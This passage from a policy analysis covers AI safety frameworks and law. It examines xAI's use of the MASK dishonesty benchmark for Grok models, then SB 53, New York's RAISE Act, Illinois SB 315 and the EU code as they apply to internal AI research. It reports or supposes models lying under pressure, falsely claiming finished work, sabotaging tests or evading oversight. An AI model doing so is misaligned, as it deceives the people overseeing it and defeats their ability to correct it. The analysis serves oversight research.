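| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, corrected 17 August | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | Limit dropped |

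Grok 4 was already in use when xAI set the limit. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes its July release. Grok 4's model card and the framework have the same date, so xAI presumably knew that its main model would pass. The score also reflects a system prompt telling Grok 4 to be honest. xAI reported that this prompt sharply reduced deception but did not publish the rate without it, which may have been over 50 per cent.

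Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, clearly exceeded the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong and the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes xAI's explanation that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post objects that the rule made no exception for a model's capabilities or intended use, and it challenges the idea that a theory of losing control could leave out coding agents. The second objection is a good one, especially for delegated research, because much of that research is coding. xAI might have appealed to its clause about benefits outweighing risks, but the explanation quoted in the post is that the risk was low.

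xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate above the limit when the model answered without reasoning first. One passage states that xAI instructs the model to be honest, but another states that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction to avoid deception. Adding a short instruction to be honest cut the rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent without. xAI recommends that developers who particularly need truthful answers turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves. The card rates the model's overall risk as low and does not mention the limit.

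Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, with the reasoning version about ten lies short of the limit on the set of 1,000 questions described in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). If those questions are a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be above the 50 per cent limit. xAI had trained the model to be honest and found that this reduced lying, but both versions lied more often than Grok 4.

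The scores from 2026 were harder for outsiders to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from a "modified version" of MASK but does not explain the changes. It also gives no score for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test's prompts interfered with the agents' instructions. xAI therefore offered the public a mode that had no score to compare with the limit.

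xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, then changed the grading. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains that MASK-Rectified does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model asked to voice a dishonest salesman in a play is not trying to deceive anyone. But a grader who was too generous about what counts as a role could excuse many of the lies that MASK was built to find. xAI did not rescore its older models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27 to 0.67 per cent came from a more honest model.

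SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate nearly three times Grok 4.5's, though still very low. This figure corrects one that xAI published five days earlier, and xAI's list of changes does not include the original number.

Outsiders also could not check whether xAI had followed the rule until after it had released a model. xAI published Grok 4's score the month after the model's release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, but the model's card is dated 14 July.

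### Why one in two?

xAI has not explained why it chose 50 per cent. For misuse it set a much stricter limit, under which a model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A limit of 1 in 20 on MASK would have blocked every Grok model in the table up to Grok 4.20. One plausible explanation is therefore that xAI picked a round number that its main model could already meet. To derive a limit from the danger instead, it would have needed some account of why a model that lies in 45 per cent of these scenarios is safe to deploy and one that lies in 55 per cent is not.

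The AI Lab Watch version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes a more basic criticism, that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". It reports that Zvi Mowshowitz agreed and that xAI had not replied.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer mentions MASK or the limit. xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable through "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the Grok 4.5 card, it calls the honesty score a release indicator instead of a pass-or-fail result. xAI probably did not drop the limit to let a failing model pass, because Grok 4.20 had scored well below the limit in April. Replacing a poor test is reasonable, but xAI replaced this one with a judgement that outsiders cannot check, and did not add the further numerical thresholds it had twice said it was planning.

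### Lying under pressure is not scheming

In MASK, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie, so a model that lies may just be doing what the operator seems to want. The Grok results fit this explanation, because a short instruction to be honest sharply cut the model's dishonesty rate. xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 might have improved because it followed instructions better. But an instruction to be honest might not change how a schemer behaves.

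A model could therefore fail MASK without scheming. It could also pass while scheming, for example by answering every factual question truthfully but weakening a safety test when it had the chance. MASK also depends on the model stating its beliefs when asked neutrally. If a model gave the same false answer to neutral questions and under pressure, the comparison would find no contradiction.

In the earlier worked example, the chance of scheming had to fall from 10 per cent to below 4.8 per cent before the lab could delegate. If schemers pass MASK as often as honest models do, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent. Lowering the limit from 50 per cent to 5 per cent would not help unless schemers were more likely than honest models to fail the stricter test.

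Some categories in MASK are still relevant to research. A model that invents statistics under pressure might invent the result of an experiment, and one that stands by an earlier falsehood might keep claiming it ran a test it had skipped. xAI could have set limits for these categories, but it published only the overall rate. It had also begun training its models against lying, which can teach a model to pass MASK without making it trustworthy in other settings.

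xAI has run tests that come closer to scheming in research, without attaching a limit to any of them:

- **False claims about work.** FalseClaimBench, an internal test in the Grok 4.5 card, compares what a coding agent claims to have done with the files it leaves behind. Grok 4.5 scored 84 per cent, where a higher score means fewer invented claims, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 59 per cent.
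- **Sabotage.** In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4 per cent of the relevant scenarios and against a user's in 14 per cent, down from 12 and 23 per cent for Grok 4. The audit tested whether the model would act unprompted against highly unethical operators, for example one who was deliberately flooding a village. It therefore reveals little about how the model would behave in ordinary research.
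- **Outside audit.** xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test for deception and scheming, but did not include their findings in the card.

FalseClaimBench would be the best basis for a rule on delegation, because it measures whether a model conceals unfinished work from the person who assigned it, during the kind of task a research model does. For example, xAI could bar a model from working on safety tests if it made false claims about more than a set share of its tasks. The Grok 4.6 card has no FalseClaimBench score, so outsiders cannot tell whether this behaviour improved or worsened.

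### Research inside xAI

The limit applied to "system deployment", and xAI did not say whether this included use by its own staff. In its August 2025 framework, xAI mentioned automated AI research only in a list of information it might publish, such as the share of its code that its models wrote.

In a revised framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the 50 per cent limit and added that it reviews "catastrophic risks like oversight evasion" before extensive internal use. This was the first provision that clearly covered research delegation. But xAI did not define "extensive", describe a test for evading oversight or specify a result that would stop the rollout. It also did not say whether a poor MASK score would affect the review.

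In the more broadly worded June 2026 framework, xAI promises to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Those risks include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Evidence that Grok was scheming could therefore lead xAI to stop using it for research. As with Google's rule, no particular finding would oblige the company to do so.

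Meanwhile, xAI has given Grok more of its AI development work. It used Grok 4.5 models to generate training examples for Grok 4.6 and used other automated checks to screen out problematic ones. It also asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which xAI now uses in its public service.

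xAI also tests its models on 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work, including checking training data, building new evaluations and diagnosing reward hacking in training runs. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1 per cent, up from 57.1 per cent for Grok 4.5. A scheming model could use any of these three tasks to influence its successor or hide a problem with it. xAI presents the higher score as progress towards models that help to train better models, and has not published a level at which it would require evidence that Grok does this work honestly.

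## Laws that hold developers to their own rules

A safety framework becomes binding when a law requires the developer to follow it and gives someone the power to penalise a breach. California did this with SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. The law requires each large developer to set its own thresholds and safeguards, and holds the developer to them. The European Union's code goes further by allowing a developer to continue only if it has judged the risk acceptable.

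### What SB 53 requires

The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, several of which bear on delegated research:

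- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow from them;
- a review of those safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Sabotaging safety research could meet this definition if it foreseeably led to such an incident, but falsifying experiments alone would not.

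SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that misreads its own rule in good faith could still break the law by not following that rule.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest developer covered by the main duties earns more than that in a day. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company deciding whether to withdraw a valuable research model would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

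### Internal use and deceptive models

SB 53 covers models that a company never releases. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either about every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to others. A company could therefore use an unreleased model for research for months while only the state received its account of the risk.

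Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth, which is close to scheming, requires only that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

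Under this definition, the sabotage that UK AISI's continuation tests provoked would not be reportable. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to pass off its code as a person's work comes closer to being reportable, because it happened outside a test. But Anthropic could reasonably argue that one such attempt did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It happened during an evaluation of hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. To be reportable, the attack would still have to involve deception of OpenAI and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after discovering the incident. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, the report would have been due by 4 August.

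A report does not oblige the developer to restrict the model. SB 53 would require that only if the developer's own framework did.

### Why a vague framework is easier to follow

Suppose two companies each find that their research model has secretly altered five safety tests in a monthly round of 200 tasks. Both add some monitoring and keep using the model. The first company has adopted the hypothetical rule described earlier, which requires suspension within two days after three concealed alterations, so it has broken its framework and can face a penalty. The second has promised only to respond appropriately to signs of misalignment. It can argue that extra monitoring was appropriate, and the Attorney General would find it hard to prove otherwise.

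The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Because OpenAI had an explicit rule on internal use, The Midas Project could allege a specific breach over GPT-5.3-Codex. It would be much harder to show that Google had wrongly called a model "very unlikely" to have harmful propensities. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with an overall judgement while SB 53 was in force, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

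According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's law required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. More detail would have made breaches easier to identify, but it would not have made the thresholds stricter, because a developer could still have described a test that every model passes.

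SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly compensates for vague frameworks. A company with such a framework still risks violating the ban if it tells the public that it will withdraw any model caught scheming when it does not intend to. The law also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General. Their reports matter because outsiders are unlikely to discover that a company ignored an internal test result.

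### Can a developer simply change its framework?

Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without the state's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law sets no waiting period before a change and doesn't stop a developer from changing the rules for a decision already under way. If a research model reached a company's limit, the company could raise the limit and publish its justification afterwards.

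The law limits such changes in two ways. First, the justification must not be materially misleading, so a company that claimed its test gave too many false alarms could be liable if its own records showed that it just wanted to use the model again. Second, the duty to comply with the framework covers the framework's own rules for amending it. If the framework reserves changes to the board and requires 30 days' notice, a manager who raises the limit overnight has broken the law as well as company policy. A developer can therefore use SB 53 to make its promises harder to abandon, but only if it first chooses to write an amendment rule into its framework.

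### The EU's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets these obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with severe risks.

Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible causes include misalignment, deception, and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI models. The code's definition of deception includes a model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Scheming and delegated research therefore both belong in the assessment.

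The code also treats a model's propensities as sources of risk in their own right. Its examples include misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and collusion with other models. Signatories must look for these tendencies as well as test the model's capabilities.

For loss of control, a signatory must set measurable risk tiers in its framework, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Each tier must be defined by capability, though the signatory may add propensities. For example, one tier might cover models that can alter a safety test without reviewers noticing, and a stricter tier might cover models that also do so unprompted. Requiring capability in every tier guards against relying entirely on a model's good behaviour.

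The signatory must leave a safety margin when it applies these tiers, to allow for weaknesses in its evidence, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability or safeguards that the model could subvert. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them and repeat the assessment.

If a company that follows the code finds its research model secretly weakening safety tests, the finding undermines the company's earlier case that the risk was acceptable. The company must then reassess the risk and update its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must stop using the model until it has fixed the problem. The code's rule resembles Google's rule for models at its tracked level, but it also covers further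 development, which Google exempts.

The code lets a company set its own tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. However, the company must justify both choices to the AI Office and describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. A careful company could list a specific finding about scheming among those conditions, but the code does not require it to.

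Signatories can also amend their frameworks, but less freely than developers in California can. They must explain each change, give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days, and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". A company that removed a useful test of scheming just before its model failed would struggle to meet that last condition.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the AI Act to enforce the underlying obligations. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, much larger than California's.

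### Models used only inside the company

The EU code clearly covers internal use of a model that is also on the European market. It defines "use" to include the company's own use, and the company must describe in its report to the AI Office how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Regulators should therefore learn about research delegation in some detail, including plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

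The timing rules are less strict. Developers must complete the full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but only lighter tests are compulsory at earlier stages. A model could therefore write training code for months before the full assessment was complete, unless the lighter tests raised concerns.

It is unclear how far EU law covers a model that a company never sells. The code refers broadly to models that signatories develop or use, but the AI Act's obligations mainly apply to models on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might claim this exclusion for an in-house research model. The Commission could reply that a model that trains and tests the company's next product is essential to providing it. SB 53 avoids this dispute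 by explicitly covering internal use.

### Who checks compliance

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The final law does not require audits.

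New York and Illinois have since adopted laws closely modelled on California's, but with different arrangements for oversight. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

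| Law | Who checks | What they receive about internal use | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General can sue | Confidential risk summaries | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | Similar summaries, on a schedule the office accepts | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditor, every year | Unredacted documents and other material reasonably necessary for the audit | January 2028 |
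| EU, AI Act and code | AI Office | Reports on how the company uses the model, including to build and test other models | Enforcement from August 2026 |

New York's office could reduce the advantage developers gain from keeping their frameworks vague. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how developers handle each risk. The office can write rules to implement the law, and those rules could specify how much detail is enough. It can also consider further reporting requirements, but it has no explicit power to set a threshold for scheming.

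Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit is broader than the external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which Anthropic's policy requires only in certain cases.

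An auditor could use a company's logs to check whether it suspended a model within two days, as its framework required. If the framework required only that risk be acceptable, the auditor could still check whether the right people made the decision and had the relevant test results. But the audit only checks whether the company followed its framework, so a company could pass even if its framework allowed it to keep using a model it knew was scheming.

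The EU's AI Office has wider powers to question a company's judgement, but it needs enough specialists to use them. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office.

The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex has been the main public test of how these laws apply to misalignment. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is unclear whether the state has begun to enforce SB 53 on safeguards against misaligned models or on internal research use. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that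 it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.
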